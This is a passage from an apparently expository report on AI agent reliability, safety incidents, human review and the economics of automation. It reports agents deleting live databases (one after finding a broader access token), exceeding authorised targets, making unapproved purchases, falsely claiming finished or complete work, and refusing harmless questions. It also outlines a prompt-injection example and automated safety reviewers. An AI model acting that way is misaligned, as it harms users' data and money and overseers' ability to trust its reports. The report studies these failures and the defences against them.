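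Simulating changes could answer part of this objection. It can show how much work it would take to add a second depot, but not how likely the wholesaler is to open one. Suppose preparing the system for a second depot takes 10 days of work now, while adding one later without that preparation would take 30. Preparing is worthwhile only if the chance of a second depot is more than one in three. The owner may have a good idea of that chance, or may have already looked at a building, but the training environment wouldn't include this information.

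An agent could ask the owner, so humans would not have to gather all the requirements themselves. OpenAI reports that Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. Training on simulated changes might improve this skill if the environment included a simulated owner who knew about the depot and mentioned it only when asked. But the environment's designers would still have to make the changes realistic. If most changes added file formats, for example, agents would learn to make formats easy to add, just as the Berkeley search learned a single pattern of server availability.

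An agent may eventually choose better architectures than most people do, but the wholesaler might still want a named person to be responsible for deciding whether a cheaper service is worth an occasional lost booking, because that decision depends partly on how the firm wants to treat its customers. The architect's other work, including most of the technical choices in the table, looks easier to automate if developers can build realistic sequences of changes. So far the evidence comes from short sequences, and even on these the best agents fail at least one test at more than 80 percent of the stages.

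## Consistent behaviour and harmful actions

The wholesaler needs to know its agent's average success rate, whether the agent fails on the same kinds of report each time, and whether a failure means ten minutes of corrections or a deleted database.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose agent A always passes the same 80 percent of its tasks and never passes the rest, while agent B has an 80 percent chance of passing each task. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish such agents by running every task several times and calculating

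outcome consistency = the mean of (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that pass. A task scores 1 if every attempt has the same result, and 0 if half pass and half fail. Agent A scores 1, because *p* is either 1 or 0 on all its tasks. Agent B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. Its chance of passing one task five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent.

Testing each task only a few times makes an agent look more consistent than it is. With five attempts per task, agent B would score about 0.49 on average, because a third of its tasks would pass all five times by chance and count as perfectly consistent.

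### What the four dimensions measure

Consistency also covers whether an agent takes similar actions in a similar order and uses similar amounts of time and money when it repeats a task. A report that costs $1 one month and $50 the next is hard to budget for, even if it is correct both times.

Robustness is an agent's success rate in changed conditions divided by its normal success rate. Rabanser and colleagues changed the conditions by rewording the instructions, changing data formats and making software tools fail. An agent that passes 80 percent of tasks normally and 72 percent with reworded instructions scores 0.9 for that change.

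Predictability depends on the confidence an agent states in its own work. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of its reports are correct when it states 80 percent confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident in its correct reports than in its incorrect ones. If agent B stated 80 percent confidence every time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the manager could not tell which reports to check.

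Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm results:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a medium violation on 4 percent of tasks scores 0.98, and so does one that commits a serious violation on 2 percent. The difference would matter a great deal to the wholesaler, so it should look at the individual violations as well as the score.

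### Two years of small gains

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web searches and files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They ran every task five times, reworded each instruction five ways and injected software faults with a probability of 20 percent.

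Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents usually handled software faults well, but rewording an instruction could still make them fail. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. Newer models were also better calibrated, but they were not reliably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and on GAIA some of the latest were worse at this.

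Outcome consistency remained low, but the formula may explain part of the slow progress. An agent's score can fall as its accuracy rises from low to moderate, then rise as accuracy improves further. On the leaderboard of Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which Rabanser's team maintains, the least accurate agent passes 16.7 percent of tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, because it fails most tasks every time. An agent that passes 50.3 percent scores 0.55, and one that passes 79 percent scores 0.87.

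The study is also limited because it used one scaffold for each test and had a language model judge the safety violations. Results also vary a lot with the kind of work. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency score of 0.61 on one test and 0.84 on the other.

### Whether better models will be consistent too

An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, which suggests that models will become reliable as they improve, without separate work on reliability. An agent with a 99 percent chance of passing each task has a consistency of 0.96 and an 89 percent chance of getting twelve monthly reports right in a row. Rabanser and colleagues accept the argument for a perfect agent but think current agents are too far from perfect for it to matter much.

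Some evidence supports the objection. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested five OpenAI agents, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, on reproducing published research results from the accompanying code. Several of the researchers had also worked on the reliability study, but here the most accurate agent was also the most consistent. Predictability did not improve in the same way. The agents passed 93 percent of the time but stated an average confidence of 32 percent, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing.

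Newer models' results still vary between runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Centific, examined five public leaderboard runs of each of 66 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. It counted the tasks an agent passed on its first run but failed on at least one other.

| Model | Tasks passed on the first run | Of these, failed at least once | Share |
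|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 11 | 58 percent |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 11 | 30 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 12 | 35 percent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 13 | 28 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 21 | 49 percent |

Both newer versions passed more tasks than their predecessors and were more stable on the ones they passed, which fits the objection. But Fable 5.1 passed more tasks than GPT-6.1 Sol and was much less stable, so a buyer could not have used their scores to tell which was more consistent. The comparison between versions is also uncertain, because Sediqin and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 varied more than Opus 5 on Agents' Last Exam.

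Even five runs give only a rough measure of consistency. In one set of repeated runs on Agents' Last Exam, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores varied between passing, partial and failing on 25 percent of 87 tasks. In a second set, on 50 of those tasks, its scores varied this way on 46 percent.

More capable agents are probably more consistent, though the improvement is uneven. There is less evidence that they are better at recognising their own mistakes, so a person may still have to check every report.

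### Easy questions in several versions

Agents can be inconsistent even on simple questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers asked each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in all.

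The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right in only 86 percent of groups. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63 percent, partly because they refused to answer some harmless questions.

Astra got all 16 answers right more often than its average accuracy of 97.8 percent would suggest. If each answer had an independent 97.8 percent chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 70 percent of the time. Astra did better because it tended to get the same questions wrong on every try, so it resembles agent A more than agent B. But its failures would still be hard to anticipate. When one of the top 12 models failed in a group, it usually failed on only one of the four versions and answered the other three correctly every time. The wholesaler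 could therefore test an agent on one chart and learn little about whether it will read a very similar chart correctly.

Misreading an image caused about 73 percent of the wrong answers, which is worrying for agents that work by looking at a screen. More reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its consistency score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions, but by only 3 on visual ones.

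These results overstate how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. People answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly on a single try without tools, fewer than the top models did. Nobody tested whether people could get all 16 answers right. The questions also involved no tools or actions, so a wrong answer had no consequences.

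### Actions that do damage

An agent that can act may do harm far greater than the value of its work. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic. Suppose a wholesaler's agent makes a $100 mistake in 5 percent of its reports, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance per report of destroying records worth $1 million. On average, the ordinary mistakes cost $5 per report and the rare disaster costs $100 per report. After twelve months of good reports, the wholesaler would still know almost nothing about the larger cost.

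Deleted data is the best-documented kind of damage. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes an incident on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a test environment. According to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent had a problem with its login details, searched local files for another way in and found an access token with very broad permissions. It used the token to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the company's live database. The hosting company's system also deleted the backups, without asking for confirmation.

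Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS was down for 30 hours. The host later recovered the data and added a delay before deletions take effect. Most of this account comes from PocketOS's founder, who had reason to blame the agent and the host. Still, the damage clearly required both the agent's guess and a system that let one command delete everything.

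Newer models have made similar mistakes. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

A run of successes is weak evidence that an agent's next action will be safe. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes a September case in which a developer gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, 11 recovery jobs and told it to leave the original files alone. The first ten went well. In the last, the agent had to rebuild a test copy containing 614 folders that were links to the developer's working files. While clearing out the copy, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes. The only evidence is the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online.

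Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did harm with no attacker involved. The count comes from a company that sells security software, and it cannot give a rate because nobody knows how many agents were working without incident. But it does show that the best-known cases are not isolated.

Agents can also spend money without permission. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the required user confirmation. Records can help after such a purchase. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a Google payment system that records what information each party to a purchase received, but it does not settle who should pay for a purchase the customer never approved. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may be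 able to see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised. A firm that lets an agent order stock should therefore keep its own record of the agent's spending limit and permitted suppliers.

### How often agents misbehave in tests

OpenAI published the most useful recent figures alongside GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It tested models on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour and measured how often they caused unintended harm or otherwise acted against the user's intentions. All the models ran in the same general-purpose scaffold. OpenAI also tested its own two models with Auto-review, a safeguard that can refuse an agent's proposed action.

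| Model | Failure rate without Auto-review | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4 percent | 1.8 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5 percent | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5 percent | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3 percent | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0 percent | 4.3 percent |

Auto-review prevented about 80 percent of Sol's failures but only 25 percent of Astra's. Astra's remaining failures may be harder to recognise, in which case adding more automatic reviewers of the same kind would help less and less.

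OpenAI also tested whether models would exceed their authority when a cybersecurity task was difficult or impossible. Without the usual safeguards, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get round a refusal by Auto-review.

These are large improvements for a single generation, but OpenAI designed and scored the tests of its own product. If it chose tasks that had caused trouble for older models, the comparison would also favour Astra. Ordinary office tasks should produce far fewer failures than tasks selected to cause them. However, OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, so people may find it harder to notice when Astra misbehaves.

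### Hostile text on a web page

An agent may also do harm because somebody tricked it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that in a prompt injection attack, a malicious person gets an agent to carry out an unauthorised task. The instruction can be in a web page, an email or a document that the agent reads while working. For example, a supplier's price list might contain a line telling AI assistants to send the supplier a list of the wholesaler's customers.

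A person would see that this line has nothing to do with the job. A language model receives the manager's request and the supplier's text in the same context window, and has to work out which to obey. Training can make it better at this, but the agent cannot ignore all instructions in documents, because some are legitimate. Finance's spreadsheet might include a note to exclude a closed branch, and the agent should follow it.

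AgentDojo, a test from 2024, measures how often attacks succeed and how much useful work the agent completes with and without an attack. It measures both because an agent that refused to read any supplier's website would be safe from hostile web pages but useless for comparing prices. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study, and OpenAI's September announcement gives no separate rate for hostile web text, so Astra's 2.4 percent does not measure how often such an attack would work.

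### What precautions cost

A firm can limit the harm without knowing exactly how often its agent will fail. The main precautions all reduce what the agent can do alone.

| Precaution | In the sales report | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | The agent can read orders but cannot change them, and can email only the managers | Someone else has to correct any wrong records it finds |
| Reversible actions | Deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days, and backups need a separate login | Storage and delay, with no help once an email or payment has gone out |
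| Confirmation | A person approves the report before it goes out | The report waits until that person is free |
| Asking when unsure | The agent asks which targets finance approved | Work may stop overnight, and the agent has to recognise its doubt |

Limited permissions are the strongest of these because they don't depend on the agent's judgement. If the agent cannot email anyone outside the firm, the supplier's hidden instruction cannot make it email out the customer list. At PocketOS, a token that worked only in the test environment would have kept the agent's mistake from affecting the live database. But limited permissions are only useful if the agent cannot find credentials with broader access in a file, and they take time to design for every new job. They also can't stop the agent from misusing access that its job requires, so an agent that has to pay invoices can still pay the wrong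 one.

Requiring a manager to confirm an agent's actions works best if the agent asks rarely. If the agent took 300 actions to produce a report and the manager spent 20 seconds approving each one, the approvals would take 100 minutes, and most managers would soon start approving without reading. Asking only before the report goes out would take far less time, but it would not stop the agent from deleting files earlier in the job. The firm therefore has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous enough to require approval.

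An automatic reviewer such as Auto-review can check many more actions than a person would be willing to check. It can also stop legitimate work, and OpenAI acknowledges that its own safety checks can do this. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the paused action and let it continue, but when a firm runs the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops.

Asking when unsure is the least disruptive precaution if the agent knows when it needs help. OpenAI reports that Astra can ask a question and keep doing work that does not depend on the answer, but waits for a reply before making consequential decisions. The agents that Nadgir and colleagues tested would have been much less helpful. Suppose an agent produces 100 reports, seven of them wrong, and a person checks the 30 it is least sure about. If the agent's confidence predicts errors no better than chance, the person will catch only about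 two of the seven.

### Requirements in safety-critical industries

Aviation sets stricter requirements for failures with worse consequences. The US aviation regulator's target for catastrophic failures is no more than one per billion flight hours. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, which is too many to test in practice. Engineers instead analyse how the parts can fail and require flight software to behave the same way every time. Nuclear regulators model thousands of possible failures and set maximum response times for the computers that control a reactor. Many safety systems can also switch to a limited but safe mode when something is uncertain.

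The same methods are hard to apply to a general-purpose agent. Reliability engineering normally needs a definition of failure, a description of the demands on the system and a range of operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that all three are unclear for agents, which may encounter any web page or request. Engineers also cannot analyse a language model's parts as they would an aircraft's. Permissions and recoverable backups are easier to analyse because they are ordinary software, which is another reason to rely on them more than on the agent's good behaviour.

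A narrow job is easier to specify. The wholesaler can define a failed report, list the databases the agent will use and decide that it should stop if one is missing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a procedure that would suit such a job. Testers run the same tasks repeatedly, count attempted and blocked violations, and report each measure separately. They set the minimum acceptable results before testing begins, so nobody can lower the standard after seeing the scores.

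The minimum should depend on what the agent can do without approval. Rabanser and colleagues argue that 90 percent success may be fine for an assistant whose work a person reviews, but not for an agent that acts alone and fails unpredictably. If the wholesaler's agent only writes drafts, 20 or 30 test reports might be enough. Before letting it issue refunds by itself, the firm might want 95 percent confidence that it makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, which would take about 3,000 test refunds without a serious error. A simulated copy of the business makes that many tests practical, but it covers only the situations its designers thought to include. They might not think of a test folder that links to the live files.

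## Checking the work and working out whether automation pays

An agent may produce a wholesaler's sales report for a few dollars, but a manager still has to check it and will miss some mistakes. The manager's time and the missed mistakes can together cost more than the agent saves.

### Ways to check a deliverable

| Check | What it catches in the sales report | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Totals that differ from the ledger, missing sheets | An explanation that fits the figures but names the wrong cause |
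| A second agent | A missing branch, a chart that covers the title | Mistakes both agents make, such as trusting the draft targets |
| A person checks a sample | A mistake that recurs in many reports | A rare mistake in a report nobody opened |
| A person checks every report | Most of what the manager would object to | Whatever the reviewer is too tired or too trusting to notice |

Automatic tests can be run on every change, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. METR (2026) had maintainers of open-source projects review code changes written by agents from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. The Decoder reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes. Unlike human contributors, the agents could not respond to feedback, so some of the rejected code may have needed only small corrections.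 Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that a test written for one change may reject a different solution that works.

A second agent can look for problems that nobody wrote a test for. For the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety paired each agent with a critic, because the agents tended to overrate their own work. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief. The first agent then revises until the critic accepts the work or the budget runs out. The Center reports that this improves the results but gives no figure for the improvement.

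The researchers also tried to replace their human evaluators with an automated judge, an agent that opens the AI's work and the professional's in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. They set the judge's pass mark so that its acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' rate, then applied it to two newer models.

| Model | Projects people accepted | Projects the judge accepted |
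|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3 percent | About 3 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25 percent | 17.9 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33 percent | 18.8 percent |

The judge accepted GPT-5.5's work on 43 of 240 projects, while people accepted it on 15. If a client had relied on the judge, at least 28 of the 43 accepted projects, or about two-thirds, would have been unacceptable. The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. It could therefore help a firm choose between agents, but the firm could not rely on it to decide whether to accept a particular piece of work.

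For example, a judge would have to open the 3D file and see that the shapes did not match to recognise GPT-5.5's picture of the redesigned bathroom as a fake. Operating professional software is one of the things agents do worst, so the judge has the same weakness as the agent it is judging. The pass mark was probably also too lenient for the newer models, because their bad work looks more polished than the work used to set the mark.

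Checking a random sample of reports is a good way to estimate how often an agent fails, but it does little to catch faults in the reports left unchecked. If 5 percent of reports are faulty, a manager who checks 20 at random has a 36 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. Checking the reports most likely to be faulty helps. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined customer-service agents that reported finishing a task when the records showed otherwise. Simple programs trained on the wording of past conversations found four to eight times as many of these cases as the best language-model judge when both flagged the same number of conversations for human review. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as correct. They were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may make this mistake less often.

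### When agents report unfinished work as finished

Reviewers often start with the agent's own summary of its work, but these summaries are unreliable. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted in the models' context windows. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

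Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those runs, the final report misleadingly claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. Claude Fable 5 read every file in 47 of its 100 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 39. Agents that made this false claim missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. Newer models may do better, but nothing in the task pressured the agents to hide unfinished work.

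False reports are also common in everyday use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. They also examined a separate set of claims that agents had retracted when challenged, most of which overstated how well the task had gone. One agent said it had fixed a database's missing tables, but its new code discarded every instruction for creating them. Sorting out such a problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time.

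Software can do much of this checking by comparing the report with the log of what the agent did. If the wholesaler's agent claims to have read all the June emails, a program can count the ones it opened. Yang and colleagues also built a detector that checks each claim in a report against the log. It scored 93 percent on a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms. The same model scored about 80 percent when simply asked to find unfaithful claims, so telling the checker what to look for helps a lot. But a log can't show whether the agent understood the emails it read.

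Agents may also make fewer false claims when somebody else can see the result. In Advani's data, they falsely claimed success in nearly half of their failures on airline and retail tasks, but in only 3 percent of those on telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check whether the phone worked. The telecom tasks differed in other ways, so the customer's check may not fully explain the difference.

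### How well people review AI work

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on two errors people make with automated advice: following it when it is wrong, and missing problems it does not mention. Explanations can make people trust the advice more, though they help when checking an answer is much easier than working it out. Asking people to decide before they see the advice also helps. Before opening the June report, for instance, the manager could write down which branches probably did badly.

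The way a firm organises its reviews also affects how many errors reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment, 2,784 people reviewed suggestions from an AI. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because accepting one was less work. A firm might therefore let reviewers reject a report without having to fix it themselves. Participants who were sceptical of AI also caught more errors, which is a reason not to give all the reviewing to the staff keenest on the agent.

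Reviewing is also tiring. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,488 US workers in which 14 percent of AI users reported mental fatigue from using AI. Those who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. The survey relies on self-reports, and one of the organisations behind it is a consultancy, but the pattern is plausible because an agent that produces ten reports in the time a person takes to write one also leaves ten for somebody to read.

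Even careful experts often disagree about which of two deliverables is better. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals spent over an hour on each blind comparison and agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time. The gap is small because the experts often disagreed, so the result is weaker evidence for automated grading than it looks.

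### The cost of one assignment

Let *H* be the cost of having a person do an assignment, *A* the cost of an agent's attempt, *R* the cost of reviewing it and *p* the chance that the attempt is acceptable. If a person redoes all rejected work, the expected cost is

cost = *A* + *R* + (1 − *p*) × *H*

If *H* is $400, *A* and *R* are $50 each, and the agent succeeds 60 percent of the time, the expected cost is 50 + 50 + 0.4 × 400, or $260. The agent breaks even when its success rate *p* equals (*A* + *R*) / *H*, which is 25 percent here.

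But the formula assumes that review catches every mistake. If it misses a share *m* of the bad work, and each miss costs *D*, the expected cost becomes

cost = *A* + *R* + (1 − *p*) × [(1 − *m*) × *H* + *m* × *D*]

If review misses a tenth of the bad work and each miss costs $5,000, 4 percent of all assignments are faulty and pass review, which adds an average of $200 per assignment. Another 36 percent go back to a person, which adds $144. The total is $444, more than the $400 a person costs, and the agent now needs a success rate of about 65 percent to break even.

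| Assumptions | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| 60 percent success, review misses a tenth, each miss costs $5,000 | $444 |
| Each miss costs only $1,000 | $284 |
| The reviewer also rejects a tenth of the good work | $468 |
| A person can repair rejected work for $100 instead of redoing it | $336 |
| The agent succeeds 90 percent of the time | $186 |
| The agent succeeds 90 percent of the time and nobody reviews its work | $550 |

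Each row after the first changes only what it describes. The last row describes a real danger. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who decides how carefully to check an AI's output but bears only part of the cost of a mistake. A small change in the worker's ability or the AI's can make it rational for the worker to stop checking, so a better AI can leave the employer worse off. In the numbers above, the agent improves from 60 to 90 percent, but the cost rises from $444 to $550 because the reviewer stops checking.

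The model also sets people's error rate at zero. If 2 percent of the person's own assignments contain an unnoticed $5,000 mistake, the person's cost rises to $500 per assignment. Work that a person redoes after a rejection carries the same risk, so the agent's cost rises too, but only to $480. The agent is now slightly cheaper than the person. A firm that doesn't know its employees' error rate can easily misjudge whether the agent saves money. If the manager already reviews the person's reports, only the extra review time should count as a cost of using the agent.

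Giving the agent a second attempt before handing the work to a person may save money, depending on how consistent the agent is. With perfect review and independent attempts, it would lower the cost from $260 to $204. If the agent always fails on the same assignments, the second attempt raises the cost to $300.

The formula leaves out the cost of setting up the agent. If the agent saves $140 per assignment, $7,000 spent on permissions, tests and instructions pays for itself after 50 assignments. That might take a week for customer invoices but more than four years for a monthly report.

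### Which work pays first

The best tasks to automate are those where the agent's work is cheap to check and correct, and where a missed mistake is unlikely to do much damage. Tasks that are expensive for a person to do can still qualify, and they offer larger savings. A report that costs $400 to write is a good candidate if a person can usually fix the agent's version for $100.

The sales totals meet all three conditions, since a program can compare them with the ledger and the manager can correct them later. The page of explanation is harder to check, because the manager has to read the records to know whether the cause is right, which is much of the analyst's work. Automating the explanation may still be worthwhile if the worst result of a mistake would be an awkward meeting.

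The design of the delivery booking service is hard to check, because a good reviewer would need to consider the same alternatives as the architect. The firm may not notice a mistake for two years, and by then it may be expensive to correct. Agents can still save money on the parts of the design that the firm can check with a load test.

Review can cost more than it saves when bad work does little damage. If a bad piece of work costs $500 in all, an agent with a 60 percent success rate costs $50 + 0.4 × $500, or $250, per assignment without review and $264 with it.

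### Real prices

Patwardhan and colleagues applied the first formula to GDPval. On average, a task took a professional 404 minutes and cost $361, while reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes and cost $86. GPT-5's attempts cost less than a dollar each, 474 times cheaper than a person's if only production costs are counted. But experts preferred its work only 39 percent of the time. With the cost of reviewing every attempt and redoing the tasks where its work wasn't preferred, the expected cost was about $307 per task, only 1.18 times cheaper than using a professional alone. GPT-4o, whose work was preferred 12.5 percent of the time, made the tasks more expensive.

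These estimates are probably too pessimistic about the typical task, because a deliverable that loses to an expert's may still be usable. Other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost and rated only about 29 percent of its deliverables as bad or catastrophic. If a person redid only those, the cost would be roughly $150.

Rare catastrophic mistakes could easily cancel the saving, however. About 3 percent of GPT-5's losing deliverables, or nearly 2 percent of all its work, contained such mistakes, which include wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. If reviewers missed a tenth of these, an average cost of about $30,000 per miss would cancel the $54 saved on each task. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out such costs. Models newer than GPT-5 also succeed more often, which makes review time a larger share of the total.

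Running the agents on the freelance projects can be expensive. The 240 projects were worth more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI, or an average of at least $583. If Claude Fable 5 used its whole budget of $150 per project and review cost another $50, it would need to succeed on 34 percent of average-priced projects to break even, more than twice its actual rate. On the median project, worth $200, the client would save nothing even if the agent always succeeded. A client could still save money by using it only for the kinds of project it does well, or by stopping hopeless attempts early.

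### Time saved and lost at work

METR (2026) reviewed its two experiments in which experienced open-source developers were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each task. In early 2025, AI made tasks take 19 percent longer, although the developers had expected to finish 24 percent sooner. In the second experiment, which began in August 2025, AI made returning developers an estimated 18 percent faster and new recruits an estimated 4 percent faster. The intervals around both estimates extend to a 9 percent slowdown. The true gain is probably larger, because many developers refused to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

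*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company that wanted to double its engineers' output. The number of code changes per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09. The main estimate is that AI raised the number by a factor of 1.46, though two alternative methods gave smaller effects. In nine months, spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while the number of changes rose by a factor of 1.7. The monthly spending was still small compared with a developer's salary.

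Reviewers had trouble keeping up because each had about twice as many changes to review. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviewers covered 84 percent of changes by the end. Yet developers did not have to undo or fix changes more often than before. The automated reviewers may have been good enough, much of the earlier human review may have achieved little, or the problems may take longer to appear.

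Evidence from other companies is less encouraging. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. Individual developers produced more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than their output. The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week* describes a Workday survey which found that employees spent nearly 40 percent of the time they saved with AI correcting and redoing its work. Workday sells software to employers, and such surveys depend on people's guesses about their own time.

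Across the whole US workforce, workers estimated that AI saved 2.2 percent of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.6 percent in late 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog. This is far below the gains at the software company, partly because most employed adults had not used AI for work in the previous week. Most earlier research had also focused on the occupations with the largest time savings, the economist Anders Humlum told Fortune (2025).

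### Whether checking becomes the scarce resource

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that people's capacity to check AI's work will limit economic growth more than the supply of intelligence will. Better and cheaper computing keeps lowering the cost of having an AI do a task, but the cost of checking the result depends on people's time and experience, and on how long the consequences take to appear. Likewise, in the cost model, if an attempt costs only $1 and succeeds 95 percent of the time, the total falls to $94, and the $50 review is more than half of it.

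They divide work into four zones. The examples here come from the wholesaler.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe Industrial Zone": sales totals | "Runaway Risk Zone": a system design whose faults appear in two years |
| **Hard to automate** | "Human Artisan Zone": an animated advertisement | "Pure Tacit Zone": sensing that an old customer is about to leave |

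Catalini and colleagues worry most about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Firms have a reason to automate it anyway, because they keep the savings while others bear some of the damage. The supply of reviewers may also shrink, since people learn to judge work by doing the routine parts that firms are now automating. Using AI to check AI could give false confidence if both have the same blind spots, as happened with the automated judge in the freelance projects.

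Other economists also expect people to remain essential, but mainly for their judgement about what to do with AI. Catalini and colleagues reply that agents are acquiring this judgement themselves. But models get weak results on tasks that require judgement, so the rival view still seems a fair description of the present.

The claim that checking must remain slow and be done by people is more doubtful. Programs can already compare an agent's report with its log, and He and colleagues found no rise in code changes that were later reverted as automated reviewers took over much of the work. Their study covers only one company, and reversions are a poor measure of how easy the code will be to extend, but the result is evidence that some human review was unnecessary.

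Reviewing every assignment also stops paying once an agent is reliable enough. If a missed mistake costs $5,000, and a review costs $50 and catches nine mistakes in ten, review costs more than it saves once the agent succeeds more than 98.8 percent of the time. A firm would need about 250 checked assignments in a row without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that an agent has passed that point. A company that processes thousands of invoices could check that many in a few days and then review only a sample, but the wholesaler, with one sales report a month, would need more than 20 years.

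## From automated tasks to automated jobs

An agent could automate most of an analyst's tasks without replacing the analyst. The effect on the job depends on which tasks remain, how the firm divides its work, and how much demand for that work grows as it gets cheaper.

### When one step limits the rest

The economist Michael Kremer introduced the O-ring model in 1993, naming it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, one bad step can ruin the whole product, so the quality of each step multiplies the quality of the others:

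expected value = *V* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Here *V* is the value of a flawless product, and each *q* is the chance that one step goes well. Suppose the wholesaler's new reporting system takes five steps to build and would be worth $100,000 if flawless.

| Who does the work | Expected value |
|---|---|
| People do all five steps, with 90 percent success at each | $59,000 |
| Agents do four steps with 99 percent success, and a person does the fifth with 90 percent | $86,000 |
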